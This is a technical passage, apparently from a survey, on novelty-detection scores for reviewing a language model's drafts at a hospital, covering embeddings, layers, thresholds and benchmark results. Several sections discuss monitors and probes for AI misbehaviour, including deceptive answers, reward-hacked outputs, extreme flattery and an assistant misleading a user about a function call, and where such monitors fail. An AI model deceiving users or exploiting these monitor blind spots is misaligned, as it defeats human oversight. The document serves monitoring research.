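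The choice of k determines how quickly scores fall for a new kind of draft. With k = 1, they fall after pharmacists review one such draft, but with k = 10 they stay high until pharmacists have reviewed about ten. A larger k also makes the score less sensitive to a single unusual item in the reference set. Ren and colleagues used k = 1,000, a setting taken from earlier work on images, but that value would be useless to a hospital with only a few hundred reviewed drafts.

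They also scaled every embedding to the same length, which earlier work had found critical for good results. Scaling keeps only a vector's direction. In the two-dimensional example, it would move both A and C to (1, 0), so they would get the same score.

The program has to compare each new draft with the whole reference set. For 20,000 new drafts, 40,000 reference drafts and 1,000 numbers per embedding, that takes about 800 billion multiplications, which is a small job for a modern graphics processor. Storage grows with every draft reviewed, which doesn't happen with Mahalanobis distance.

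The method also works without embeddings, so a team can use it when a company provides token probabilities but not the model's internal vectors. At each step, a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and Darrin and colleagues averaged these distributions over the whole output. Their score is the smallest divergence between that average and the corresponding average for any reference text. Computing this score took 0.09 seconds per item, 30 times as long as Mahalanobis distance. Enlarging the reference set beyond about 1,200 texts made little difference.

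Plain nearest-neighbour distance treats a gap of a given size the same everywhere, even though some topics are naturally more varied than others. Local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing a draft's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each of the draft's k nearest neighbours, take the distance from the draft to that neighbour or the neighbour's own k-th-neighbour distance, whichever is larger.
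2. Average these distances and take the inverse, which gives the draft's local density.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the draft's own local density.

A local outlier factor near 1 means the draft is about as isolated as its neighbours. Suppose reviewed ibuprofen replies are typically 0.1 apart and replies about rare diseases are 1 apart, and a new draft of each kind is 0.8 from its neighbours. Nearest-neighbour distance gives both drafts a score of 0.8. Local outlier factor gives the ibuprofen draft about 8 and the rare-disease draft about 1. This helps if the ibuprofen draft is odd because it is wrong. But the hospital may have only a handful of reviewed drafts about rare diseases, and a new one would score near 1 just because the others are far apart too.

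### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an item into a few numbers and then tries to restore it. The program trains one on the reference embeddings and uses the squared error as the novelty score:

‖x − g(f(x))‖²,

where f compresses and g restores. The premise is that a network trained only on familiar items will restore unfamiliar ones badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark framework for reinforcement learning, warns that an expressive autoencoder can sometimes restore unfamiliar inputs with low error, so its error isn't a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

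In the two-dimensional example, a linear autoencoder that keeps just one number per draft would keep the length coordinate, because length varies most. It restores A perfectly and restores B as (0, 0), with an error of 2.25, which matches the Mahalanobis ranking of the two. But it also restores C perfectly, although C is 100 standard deviations longer than the average draft.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that all linear autoencoders have this problem, as does principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce data to the directions of greatest variation. Both methods restore any point that lies in the directions they keep, so some points arbitrarily far from the data always have zero error. Non-linear networks can fail the same way. If all the training points lie on a diagonal line, a simple network can learn to restore the whole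 line, including points far beyond the last training example. In experiments with small networks on artificial data, Bouman and Heskes also found low errors in the gaps between clusters of training points.

Other researchers had attributed such failures to networks with too much capacity, which can learn to copy any input. Bouman and Heskes report that the failures persist even when the compressed version has few dimensions. Their proof means that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a draft is familiar, though it doesn't establish how often real unfamiliar drafts get low errors.

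Recent work applies reconstruction error to the activations inside a language model, meaning the vectors it computes while processing text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model with 25 million parameters on simple children's stories without typing errors. They then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, this kind expands each vector, here from 512 numbers to 4,096 features, but training penalises it for activating many features at once. Their "energy score" has two parts:

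‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

The first part is the reconstruction error divided by s, its median on the training data. Dz is the reconstructed vector. In the second part, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. A feature active in 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active in half of them has a weight of 0. An input therefore scores high if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly or uses rare features to represent it.

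When the researchers put a typing error into half the words in a set of stories, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7, about 8%. With errors in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. The score was more useful for choosing training examples. Fine-tuning the model on misspelt stories that scored above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on those below the 10th. Choosing by energy score also gave better results than using Mahalanobis distance or entropy.

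This result is encouraging for a hospital that wants labels for training, but the test is narrow. It used artificial typing errors, and the highest-scoring stories were the most useful at one layer of the model. At some other layers, stories with middling scores were the most useful. The energy score also combines two quantities, so the result doesn't show how well reconstruction error would do alone.

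### Setting a threshold

An agent that defers to a person needs a threshold, unlike a program that only ranks drafts. For Mahalanobis distance, a chi-squared test provides one without further data. If the embeddings are Gaussian with d dimensions and the program's values for m and S are exact, the squared distances of familiar drafts follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, 5% of familiar drafts score above 5.99 and 1% above 9.21. Draft B's score of 9 is above the first threshold but below the second.

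In high dimensions, small errors in the estimated variances can make the test unreliable. With 1,000 dimensions, the 5% threshold is about 1,075, only slightly above the average score of 1,000. If the true variances were 10% larger than the program's estimates, the false alarm rate in two dimensions would rise from 5% to 6.6%. In 1,000 dimensions it would rise to about 70%, because the average familiar draft would score 1,100. The test is also invalid if the drafts form several clusters or include a few extreme ones, and it doesn't apply to the other scores because they don't follow a chi-squared distribution.

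The hospital can instead measure the false alarm rate directly on held-out reference drafts, which the program hasn't used to compute m and S or to train a network. It could set aside 1,000 ordinary drafts, score them and use the 50th-highest score as its threshold. About 5% of future ordinary drafts should then exceed the threshold, whichever scoring method the hospital uses and however the data are distributed. The drafts have to be held out because scores are usually too low on the data used to build the scoring method. For example, a stored draft is its own nearest neighbour, so its distance is 0.

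A threshold set from held-out drafts fails when those drafts don't resemble ordinary traffic. During flu season, many routine drafts might exceed a threshold set in June. If the hospital takes its held-out drafts from those selected for novelty, unusual drafts will be overrepresented and the threshold will be too high. A small sample also makes an extreme threshold unreliable, because a 1% threshold based on 100 drafts depends on one or two of them.

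Neither method controls how many novel drafts the detector misses, because that depends on what the novel drafts look like. Darrin and colleagues note that people usually tune thresholds with OOD examples, which a real team may not have. They instead set their threshold so that at least 80% of familiar data would pass, reasoning that even carefully built datasets can contain many outliers. At the hospital, that threshold could send up to 4,000 ordinary drafts a week to two pharmacists who can read 200.

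Flagging a fixed share of each batch avoids overloading reviewers. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) treats the 5% of items with the highest reconstruction errors as anomalies. Such a rule flags 5% of drafts whether none of them are new or 30% concern a new drug. In the second case, it misses at least five-sixths of the drafts about the drug. The hospital's top 200 has the same weakness. The hospital could still count how many drafts exceed a held-out threshold each week, and a jump from the expected 1,000 to 3,000 would show that the traffic had changed.

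### Choosing between scores

Different scores can select almost entirely different drafts. On stories with typing errors in 20% of the words, Suresh and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.09 between their energy score and Mahalanobis distance. Two hospitals with the same drafts and reference set could therefore send their pharmacists quite different lists if they used different scores.

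There is no formula that works best on every embedding. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several scores on photographs, using two image classifiers and eight sets of unfamiliar images. These were the average AUROCs:

| Score | ResNet-50 classifier | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.740 | 0.894 |
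| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.856 | 0.890 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.872 | 0.874 |

Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the three on one classifier and the best on the other, while the performance of nearest-neighbour distance hardly changed. For text, Xiao and Fan (2025) found in *Text-ADBench* that embedding quality had a large effect on detection. On embeddings from large language models, deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance, so a hospital would have little reason to start with an autoencoder.

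## Which representation of an output to measure

A score computed on embeddings can use only the differences that the embedding preserves. If two drafts have the same vector, they get the same Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and reconstruction error, whatever the reference set contains. The hospital could take its embeddings from a general text encoder, or from the hidden states of the policy or the reward model. Hidden states are the vectors that a language model computes for each token at each layer.

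### Three sources of embeddings

A general text encoder is a separate network that embeds texts by meaning. Its embeddings change with topic and language, so the reply in Latin verse would stand out. The hospital could also keep the same encoder when it replaces the policy, so old scores would stay comparable with new ones. But if the encoder receives only the reply, its embedding can't reflect whether the reply fits the question.

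The policy's hidden states depend on all preceding text, including the prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses honest and deceptive samples whose answers are byte-identical and only the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) differs. An encoder given only the answers would produce the same vector for both. Probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states, separated the two almost perfectly, and three of the five reached an AUROC of 1.000. However, the probes learned from labelled examples and may have detected little more than the instruction itself. On a test set where the deception was in the content of the answer, the best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.706.

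A reward model is trained to predict human preferences, so its hidden states should keep differences that affected the preference labels and may lose others. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's final hidden state. If a draft with the wrong dose and one with the right dose have the same final hidden state, they get the same reward, and a novelty score based on that state will also be the same for both. The hospital would then miss some of the errors it most needs a pharmacist to catch.

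*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found signs that guard models lose some distinctions between conversations. Guard models are language models fine-tuned (trained further) to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. When the researchers plotted one guard model's hidden states, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Conversations with extreme flattery lay along the same line, although the training data contained nothing like them. The researchers think the hidden states had lost distinctions that didn't matter in training.

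They also report that Mahalanobis distance helped most on the data furthest from this line, but only in relative terms. It raised the share of insecure code that the monitor caught from 0% to 3.2%, and the share of extreme flattery from 55.7% to 62.2%. Results may also not transfer between reward models, since hacked outputs are outliers in one reward model's latent space but not reliably in another's.

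### From many token vectors to one

A draft of 100 tokens has 100 vectors at each layer, but most scores need a single vector. The usual solution is to average them, which is called mean pooling. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what averaging can lose. Each familiar text has two tokens, one with a vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Each foreign text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The two kinds of text have no tokens in common, but both average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the averages can separate them.

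AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. It starts from the fact that squared Mahalanobis distance equals a sum of squared differences along a set of directions w:

Σ over directions j of (wⱼᵀz̄ − wⱼᵀm)²,

where z̄ is the draft's average token vector and m is the reference mean. AP-OOD computes a separate average for each direction, giving a token with vector z a weight proportional to exp(β wⱼᵀz). It pools all the tokens of the reference set in the same way. If β is 0, every token has the same weight, and with as many directions as dimensions the score is ordinary Mahalanobis distance again.

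In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar tokens have values of 2 and −2 along w, so their weights are 98% and 2% and their weighted average is 1.93. The reference set also gives 1.93, so a familiar text has a distance of 0. Both foreign tokens have a value of 0 along w, so their average is 0 and the squared difference from the reference set is 3.7. AP-OOD can learn its directions from reference texts alone by making the distances of those texts small, with a penalty that keeps the directions from shrinking to zero.

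Hofmann and colleagues compared AP-OOD with Mahalanobis distance with mean pooling on a summariser trained on BBC articles. They measured the share of unfamiliar texts that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With embeddings of the input articles, Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.7% of unfamiliar texts on average and AP-OOD accepted 4.7%. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the shares were 92.2% and 12.9%. With embeddings of the generated summaries, which are closer to the hospital's drafts, the averages were 41.5% and 16.3%.

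The gains were much smaller for translation, where AP-OOD still accepted 70.4% of foreign texts using output embeddings. On legal texts its AUROC was 0.574, worse than Mahalanobis distance at 0.642. It also learned from 100,000 reference texts, and the two pharmacists would need more than nine years to review that many drafts.

A simpler alternative is to use only the last token. In a language model that processes text from left to right, this is the only token whose hidden state can depend on the whole text. Feng and colleagues compared the options using a guard model that caught 38.8% of unfamiliar misbehaviour on its own. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 39.3% with mean pooling and 44.8% with the last token. The last token had no such advantage in the language model from which the guard model was fine-tuned. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the guard model's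 classifier, which is attached to that token.

The probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gave the opposite result. On unfamiliar data, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.722 with mean pooling and 0.571 with the last token. The hospital would have to compare the two on its own model.

Averaging is especially harmful for long outputs such as transcripts of AI agents. An abnormal step of 50 tokens contributes only 0.5% of the tokens averaged in a 10,000-token transcript. Feng and colleagues saw this kind of dilution with perplexity, which worked poorly when an assistant misled the user about a function call and only a few tokens were unusual. A team could score each step separately and keep the highest score, but long transcripts would then tend to score higher just because they have more steps.

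### Which layer to use

Different kinds of anomaly can show up at different layers of a language model. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used 1,000 ordinary English sentences to fit a Gaussian to the token vectors at each layer of three language models. They then compared the scores of normal and faulty sentences, mostly in pairs that differed by one word.

In RoBERTa, the best of the models, grammatical errors such as "the cats won't eating" raised the score starting at about the third or fourth of its 12 layers. Errors of meaning, such as cats that "bake" their food, generally had no effect until about the ninth layer. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which prosecutors accuse sheriffs, rather than defendants, of a crime, had almost no effect at any layer.

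RoBERTa's own word predictions favoured the plausible word in 94% of pairs like the one about sheriffs, while the Gaussian score was right in 48.5%, no better than chance. The model therefore had the relevant information, but distance from typical vectors didn't capture it. A draft that recommends a real drug for the wrong condition is implausible in much the same way.

The lower layers mostly reflected how common each word was, so a score based on them would send the pharmacists drafts with rare drug names. The last layer was also a poor choice because accuracy dropped sharply there in all three models. The best layers were the ninth in BERT, the eleventh in RoBERTa and the sixth in XLNet. These models are small by current standards, and the pattern varied even among them. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical errors clearly raised the score.

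### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can make an embedding better at registering one kind of difference and worse at another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, measured this with embeddings from RoBERTa before and after they fine-tuned it as a classifier. Their average AUROCs for background shifts (such as a different source of film reviews) and semantic shifts (such as a new news category) were:

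| Score | Embedding | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Before fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis distance | After fine-tuning | 0.723 | 0.885 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Before fine-tuning | 0.927 | 0.787 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | After fine-tuning | 0.726 | 0.895 |

Replacing the embedding changed the results far more than replacing the formula. A background shift between two sets of film reviews shows why. The familiar reviews averaged 19 tokens and the unfamiliar ones 230, so length alone almost identified the source. But length doesn't help a classifier tell praise from criticism. As fine-tuning continued, the embeddings became less useful for predicting a sentence's length or detecting swapped words, and the AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar reviews fell.

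To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues tried training methods that preserve more of the original features. On background shifts, the most effective method reduced the share of foreign texts accepted from 81% to 60%, but the original model accepted only 30%. On semantic shifts, it increased the share accepted from 34% to 42%. Combining the distances from the original and fine-tuned models worked better, accepting on average 8 percentage points fewer foreign texts than the best earlier method.

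Some of this loss might help the hospital, because an embedding that discards length and formatting would flag fewer replies that are correct but look unusual. But the hospital can't rely on fine-tuning to remove every harmless difference, because Feng and colleagues' guard model still placed harmless conversations in Swahili far from English ones.

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, so the hospital could also measure each draft's distance from the reference set in both models. If a draft is far from the set in the original model but close to it in the reward model, it probably differs in a way that preference training has suppressed. A pharmacist could then check whether the difference matters.

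### The path across layers

Short answers are a problem for any embedding of the finished text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that very different mathematical questions can have the same answer. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. In one set of easy arithmetic, 16,136 output tokens had only 14 distinct values, while 10,000 tokens of translated text had 2,980. Answers therefore crowd into one region, which the researchers call "pattern collapse".

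Their TV score (for trajectory volatility) measures how the embedding changes on the way to that region. The program averages the answer's token vectors at each layer and computes f, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference answers at that layer. For a model with L layers, the score is

(1/L) × Σ |f(layer l) − f(layer l−1)|.

Suppose a familiar answer has distances of 10, 12, 11 and 12 at successive layers, and a foreign one has 10, 30, 5 and 12. Both end at 12, so the final embedding doesn't separate them. But the average absolute change between layers is 1.3 for the familiar answer and 17.3 for the foreign one.

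Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 360 simple arithmetic problems, then tried to separate its answers to similar problems from its answers to questions from other datasets. When the other questions were much harder mathematics, the final output embedding had an AUROC of 0.749 and the TV score had one of 0.988. When they were other sets of fairly simple problems, the AUROCs were 0.445 for the final embedding and 0.926 for the TV score. After about layer 20 of 32, the embeddings soon settled for answers to problems like those in training, but kept changing a lot for answers to the other questions. The researchers also offer a proof that when final embeddings are crowded together, the paths they took through the layers are more likely to differ. The proof assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent, which is unrealistic because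 each layer builds on the previous one.

These AUROCs are for recognising foreign questions, and the TV score was much worse at identifying wrong answers. Its rank correlation with correctness was only about 0.15 for Llama 2 (1 would be perfect agreement). Even this correlation may partly reflect the difficulty of the foreign questions, since it was calculated on foreign and familiar questions together.

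*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) adapted the TV score to texts that a model reads instead of answers that it writes. Toxic messages usually scored as less novel than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.311, or 0.411 after matching the two groups for length. Another path-based score reached an AUROC of 0.919 on spam but only 0.530 after matching, so most of its success depended on length. These results don't contradict the ones for mathematics, but they show that success there doesn't guarantee success on other tasks.

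Saghir also found that distance can rank texts backwards even when the embedding contains useful information. A classifier trained on labelled examples, using nine features of the path across layers, detected hate speech with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from the ordinary texts, using the same features, gave 0.444. The centre of the hateful texts was further from the reference, but the texts were more tightly clustered. A group's mean squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread. If ordinary texts have a centre at distance 0 and a spread of 9, their mean squared distance is 9. Hateful texts with a centre at distance 1 and a spread of 4 have a mean squared distance of 5.

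Other researchers use the path to predict errors directly. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) finds that correct outputs follow smoother paths than incorrect ones. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trains a small network to predict errors in medical reasoning from changes in the direction and size of embeddings across the middle and late layers. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instead follows a probe's readings as a model reasons. On mathematics problems, this beat a single reading in 38 of 49 tests on unseen categories, but the gains didn't transfer to another dataset. The hospital could train a similar probe on its pharmacists' verdicts, but this would produce a classifier for known errors instead of a novelty score.

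### Prompt and response together

A prompt can be harmless or dangerous depending on its meaning, and the response may show which meaning applies. In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) gives the example of a question about how to kill a child, which might concern violence or a "child process" on a computer. PROOD embeds the prompt and the response separately and joins the two vectors end to end. It fits one Gaussian to examples of an unwanted category and another to examples outside it, then compares how probable a new prompt-response pair is under each.

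PROOD ignores most covariances but keeps those between matching coordinates of the prompt and response. This could help detect a response that gives the adult dose of paracetamol to a parent who asked about a baby. Suppose a coordinate reflects the patient's age, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both prompts and responses, and has a correlation of 0.9 between them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 if both values are 1, but 20 if the prompt's value is 1 and the response's is −1. Without the covariance, both pairs would score 2.

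On a benchmark of harmful requests disguised with junk text, PROOD had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.821 for an earlier method that used only prompts. Tint suggests that the responses helped because they contained no junk. But the experiments don't include PROOD on prompts alone, so some of the gain may come from its other features. When the method used every covariance it failed completely on all three benchmarks because it had only a few hundred training examples.

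PROOD also needs a description of each unwanted category, from which a language model writes 200 examples and 200 counterexamples, so it tests for named problems instead of general novelty. The hospital could fit a single Gaussian to the joined vectors of reviewed pairs and use distance from it as a novelty score, but PROOD's results don't show how well that would work.

### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders re-express hidden states as a few active features out of thousands, and novelty can be measured on those features too. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested an existing anomaly detector trained only on safe text. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, its average AUROC rose from 0.692 with ordinary hidden states to 0.806 with sparse features. Selecting features by how often they were active on safe text added another 0.119 and 0.090 on the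 two largest models, but made little difference on the other four.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) applies the idea of a path to these features. Its method learns from familiar text how the active features change from one layer to the next, then flags text where those changes are unusual. Many features have descriptions in words, so the hospital could use them to show its pharmacists why a draft scored high.

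The features may be unstable. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn very different features, so retraining the autoencoder might reorder the pharmacists' list. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. It found features that worked well within individual domains, but their performance on other datasets varied widely.

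### One wrong digit

Suppose a patient writes that her clinic prescribed 3 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner. The policy produces two 100-token drafts that differ only in the dose: one says "3 mg" and the other says "8 mg". With mean pooling, changing that one token moves the average by only a hundredth of the difference between the two tokens' vectors, plus the effect of any small changes in the vectors of the surrounding tokens.

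General embeddings also represent numbers poorly. Wang and colleagues found that "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to "8-0+9=?", which requires similar arithmetic, but 0.83 to an algebraic expression with powers. They attribute this to shared symbols.

The other representations don't reliably solve the problem. Attention pooling could give the digit more weight, but 8 mg is a normal dose for some patients, so the token may be just as familiar. The TV score is designed to detect unfamiliar questions, and this question is ordinary. The policy's hidden states could reflect the conflict with the prompt, but the RoBERTa results show that a distance score can miss information that the model's own predictions reflect. A reward model might distinguish the drafts if its preference data included similar mistakes.

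With most of these embeddings, the two drafts would probably be next to each other in the ranking, so the pharmacists would read both or neither. A program that compares the dose in the prompt with the dose in the draft would catch the error directly.

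## How well detectors recognise unfamiliar text

A detector that misses a wrong digit may still be good at recognising text from an unfamiliar source. Researchers usually test this by mixing texts that resemble the reference set with unfamiliar ones and calculating how often the detector gives the unfamiliar text the higher score. The unfamiliar texts may be accurate, so the results don't show whether reviewing them would find errors.

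### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues ran an influential early set of these tests on text generators in 2022. They gave their BBC-trained summariser articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications, stories from Reddit, forum threads and chat dialogues. The two news collections were near-OOD and the other three far-OOD. Word counts supported this division, since the news collections shared about two to five times as many words and phrases with the BBC articles as the others did. These were the AUROCs for scores computed on the summaries:

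| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Trained classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

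Perplexity was worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Averaging it over ten runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time, raised the AUROC only to 0.497, still just below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The embedding scores did much better, and the relative distance was nearly perfect on far-OOD text.

Scores computed from the summaries often detected unfamiliar text better than scores computed from the articles. For CNN and Daily Mail, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 on the summaries and 0.651 on the articles. Ren and colleagues suggest that the summariser's failures, such as repeated text or irrelevant summaries, look very different from human summaries. If so, the detector was partly recognising broken output rather than unfamiliar subjects. That ability would help the hospital catch a policy that has started to produce nonsense, but the result is weaker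 evidence that the score would pick out a fluent draft about a new drug.

The translation results were more mixed. Ren and colleagues trained a translation model on English and French sentence pairs and tested it on sentences from other sources. Relative Mahalanobis distance, computed on the translations, scored 0.939 for the Koran, 0.951 for computing texts and 0.959 for film and television subtitles. It scored 0.355 for legal text, which means it usually ranked legal sentences as more familiar than new sentences from the model's training domain.

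Shared vocabulary may explain this. About 48.8% of the distinct words in a sample of the legal text also appeared in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source. The background correction also made detection worse. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.482, close to guessing. The legal sentences were unusually far from general web text, so subtracting that distance lowered their scores. With a different web background, the AUROC fell to 0.259. A detector could miss a draft about a newly approved drug in the same way if the draft shares nearly all its words with drafts the pharmacists have already read.

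### Larger language models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of test on LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector as each text's embedding. One of their scores was cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between a text's embedding and those of known texts.

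Far-OOD text was easy to detect. Even without fine-tuning, the smallest model's embeddings separated film reviews and newsgroup posts from other datasets with AUROCs of at least 0.990, using either cosine or Mahalanobis distance. For a near-OOD test, the researchers treated half of the request types in a banking assistant dataset as known and tried to detect the others. Cosine distance achieved an AUROC of 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the known types raised its AUROC to 0.964. The remaining errors involved requests with very similar meanings, such as a question about the balance on a customer's bills when the known type was about bank balances.

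Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is the best detector for large language models, but their numbers support a narrower claim. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, cosine distance was ahead in five, and one was a tie. Most of the gaps were tiny. Cosine distance had a large advantage only when examples were scarce. These are the AUROCs for the banking requests after fine-tuning:

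| Known examples of each type | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.863 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.968 |
| All | 0.958 | 0.964 |

Mahalanobis distance needs many examples, so cosine distance is attractive in the pharmacists' first weeks, when they have reviewed only a few hundred drafts.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the shape of the embedding space. In RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, the average cosine similarity between two assistant requests was 0.9991, or an angle of about 2.4 degrees. All the embeddings lay in a narrow cone, so angles hardly distinguished them. In the smallest LLaMA model, the average was 0.473, or about 62 degrees. They call LLaMA's embeddings isotropic, meaning evenly spread in all directions, although a perfectly even spread would give an average near 0.

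This can't be the whole explanation, because cosine distance also worked well on RoBERTa in some tests. Before fine-tuning, it separated newsgroup posts from other datasets with an AUROC of 0.998, the same as on LLaMA. It did worse on film reviews, with 0.919 against LLaMA's 0.990. A narrow cone makes the differences between angles small, but a detector can still use them to rank texts correctly.

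Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used probabilities instead of embeddings. They scored each text by dividing its probability under the original language model by its probability under a version fine-tuned on familiar text. Familiar texts score low because fine-tuning makes them more probable. The score separated newsgroup posts from other datasets almost perfectly. On unsupported requests to a virtual assistant it reached 0.917, while a Mahalanobis detector that also used the request types reached 0.982.

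Zhang and colleagues also compared scoring a question with scoring the model's answer, which is closer to what the hospital needs. They gave a model specialised in mathematics a set of general reading-comprehension questions. The AUROC was 0.214 when they scored the question, 0.638 for the answer on its own and 0.739 for the answer given the question. The answers helped show that the questions were unfamiliar because the model treated everything as a calculation. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that had them and answered 30. With a model specialised in law, however, the AUROC was 0.908 for the answer on its own and only 0.392 for the answer given the question. Scoring the answer on its own was the only option that beat guessing in every test.

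### When the unfamiliar text shares a source

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a large language model to write examples of unfamiliar text and trained a smaller model to recognise them. With online comments as the familiar text, their detector distinguished mathematics problems and computer code from the comments perfectly (AUROC 1.000 for each).

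They also tested it on a dataset of prompts and responses sorted by type of harm. The familiar pairs concerned unethical but non-violent behaviour. The AUROC was 0.846 when the unfamiliar pairs concerned adult content, drugs and weapons, and 0.744 when they concerned discrimination and hate speech. In the second case, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 66% of unfamiliar ones. Training on real examples of the unfamiliar categories instead of invented ones raised the AUROCs only to 0.945 and 0.864.

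The hospital's task is more like the test on types of harm. A draft about a new drug has the same format, author and audience as the other drafts, so a detector can't rely on the differences that make computer code easy to tell from online comments.

### SCOPE and its guarantees

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *SCOPE*, a detector for services that should answer only certain kinds of request, such as a shop's assistant that handles orders and returns. It rejects unsupported requests before the language model writes an answer. It combines a score, a threshold and a running test of whether the incoming requests have changed.

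The score is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state. It learns from familiar requests and some examples of unfamiliar ones, and the researchers use a separate set of examples to choose the layer where it works best. The threshold comes from held-out familiar requests, as in the hospital's method of setting aside ordinary drafts. If ε is the share of familiar requests that the service is willing to reject and M is the number of held-out requests, the chance of rejecting a new familiar request is at most

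ε + 1/(M + 1).

With ε = 5% and 999 held-out requests, the limit on the share of familiar requests rejected is 5.1%. It holds only if the held-out requests and future familiar ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The limit applies to the average over possible held-out samples, so the rejection rate at a particular threshold can exceed it. In one of the researchers' tests, the detector rejected 8.6% of familiar requests when the target was 5%.

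The running test starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after every request. Let b be the limit above and p the rejection rate that the team would expect if the traffic had changed. The program multiplies the evidence by

- p/b if the detector rejects the request
- (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it accepts the request.

If the true rejection rate is b, the average multiplier is b × p/b + (1 − b) × (1 − p)/(1 − b) = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. At lower rejection rates, it shrinks on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality implies at most a 1% chance that the evidence ever reaches 100, however often somebody checks it.

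Li and colleagues set p to 30%. With b at about 5%, each rejection multiplies the evidence by 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. Three rejections in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 216. If the detector rejects 20% of requests, the evidence reaches 100 after roughly 40 requests. If it rejects 10%, twice the normal rate, the evidence tends to shrink, so these settings would probably miss a small increase in unfamiliar requests.

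The running test could alert the hospital to a change in traffic, such as a surge of questions about a recall, but it wouldn't identify which drafts to review. Like the hospital's own threshold, SCOPE limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar requests the detector misses.

### Rewording and new requests

Li and colleagues tested SCOPE on seven language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All seven separated film reviews from sentences in a translation dataset almost perfectly. Results were much worse for questions from bank customers, which a standard dataset sorts into 77 types. The researchers treated 38 types as supported and the other 39 as unsupported. They also had a language model reword 500 supported questions without changing what the customer wanted.

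With the threshold set to reject about 5% of familiar questions, several scores gave these results:

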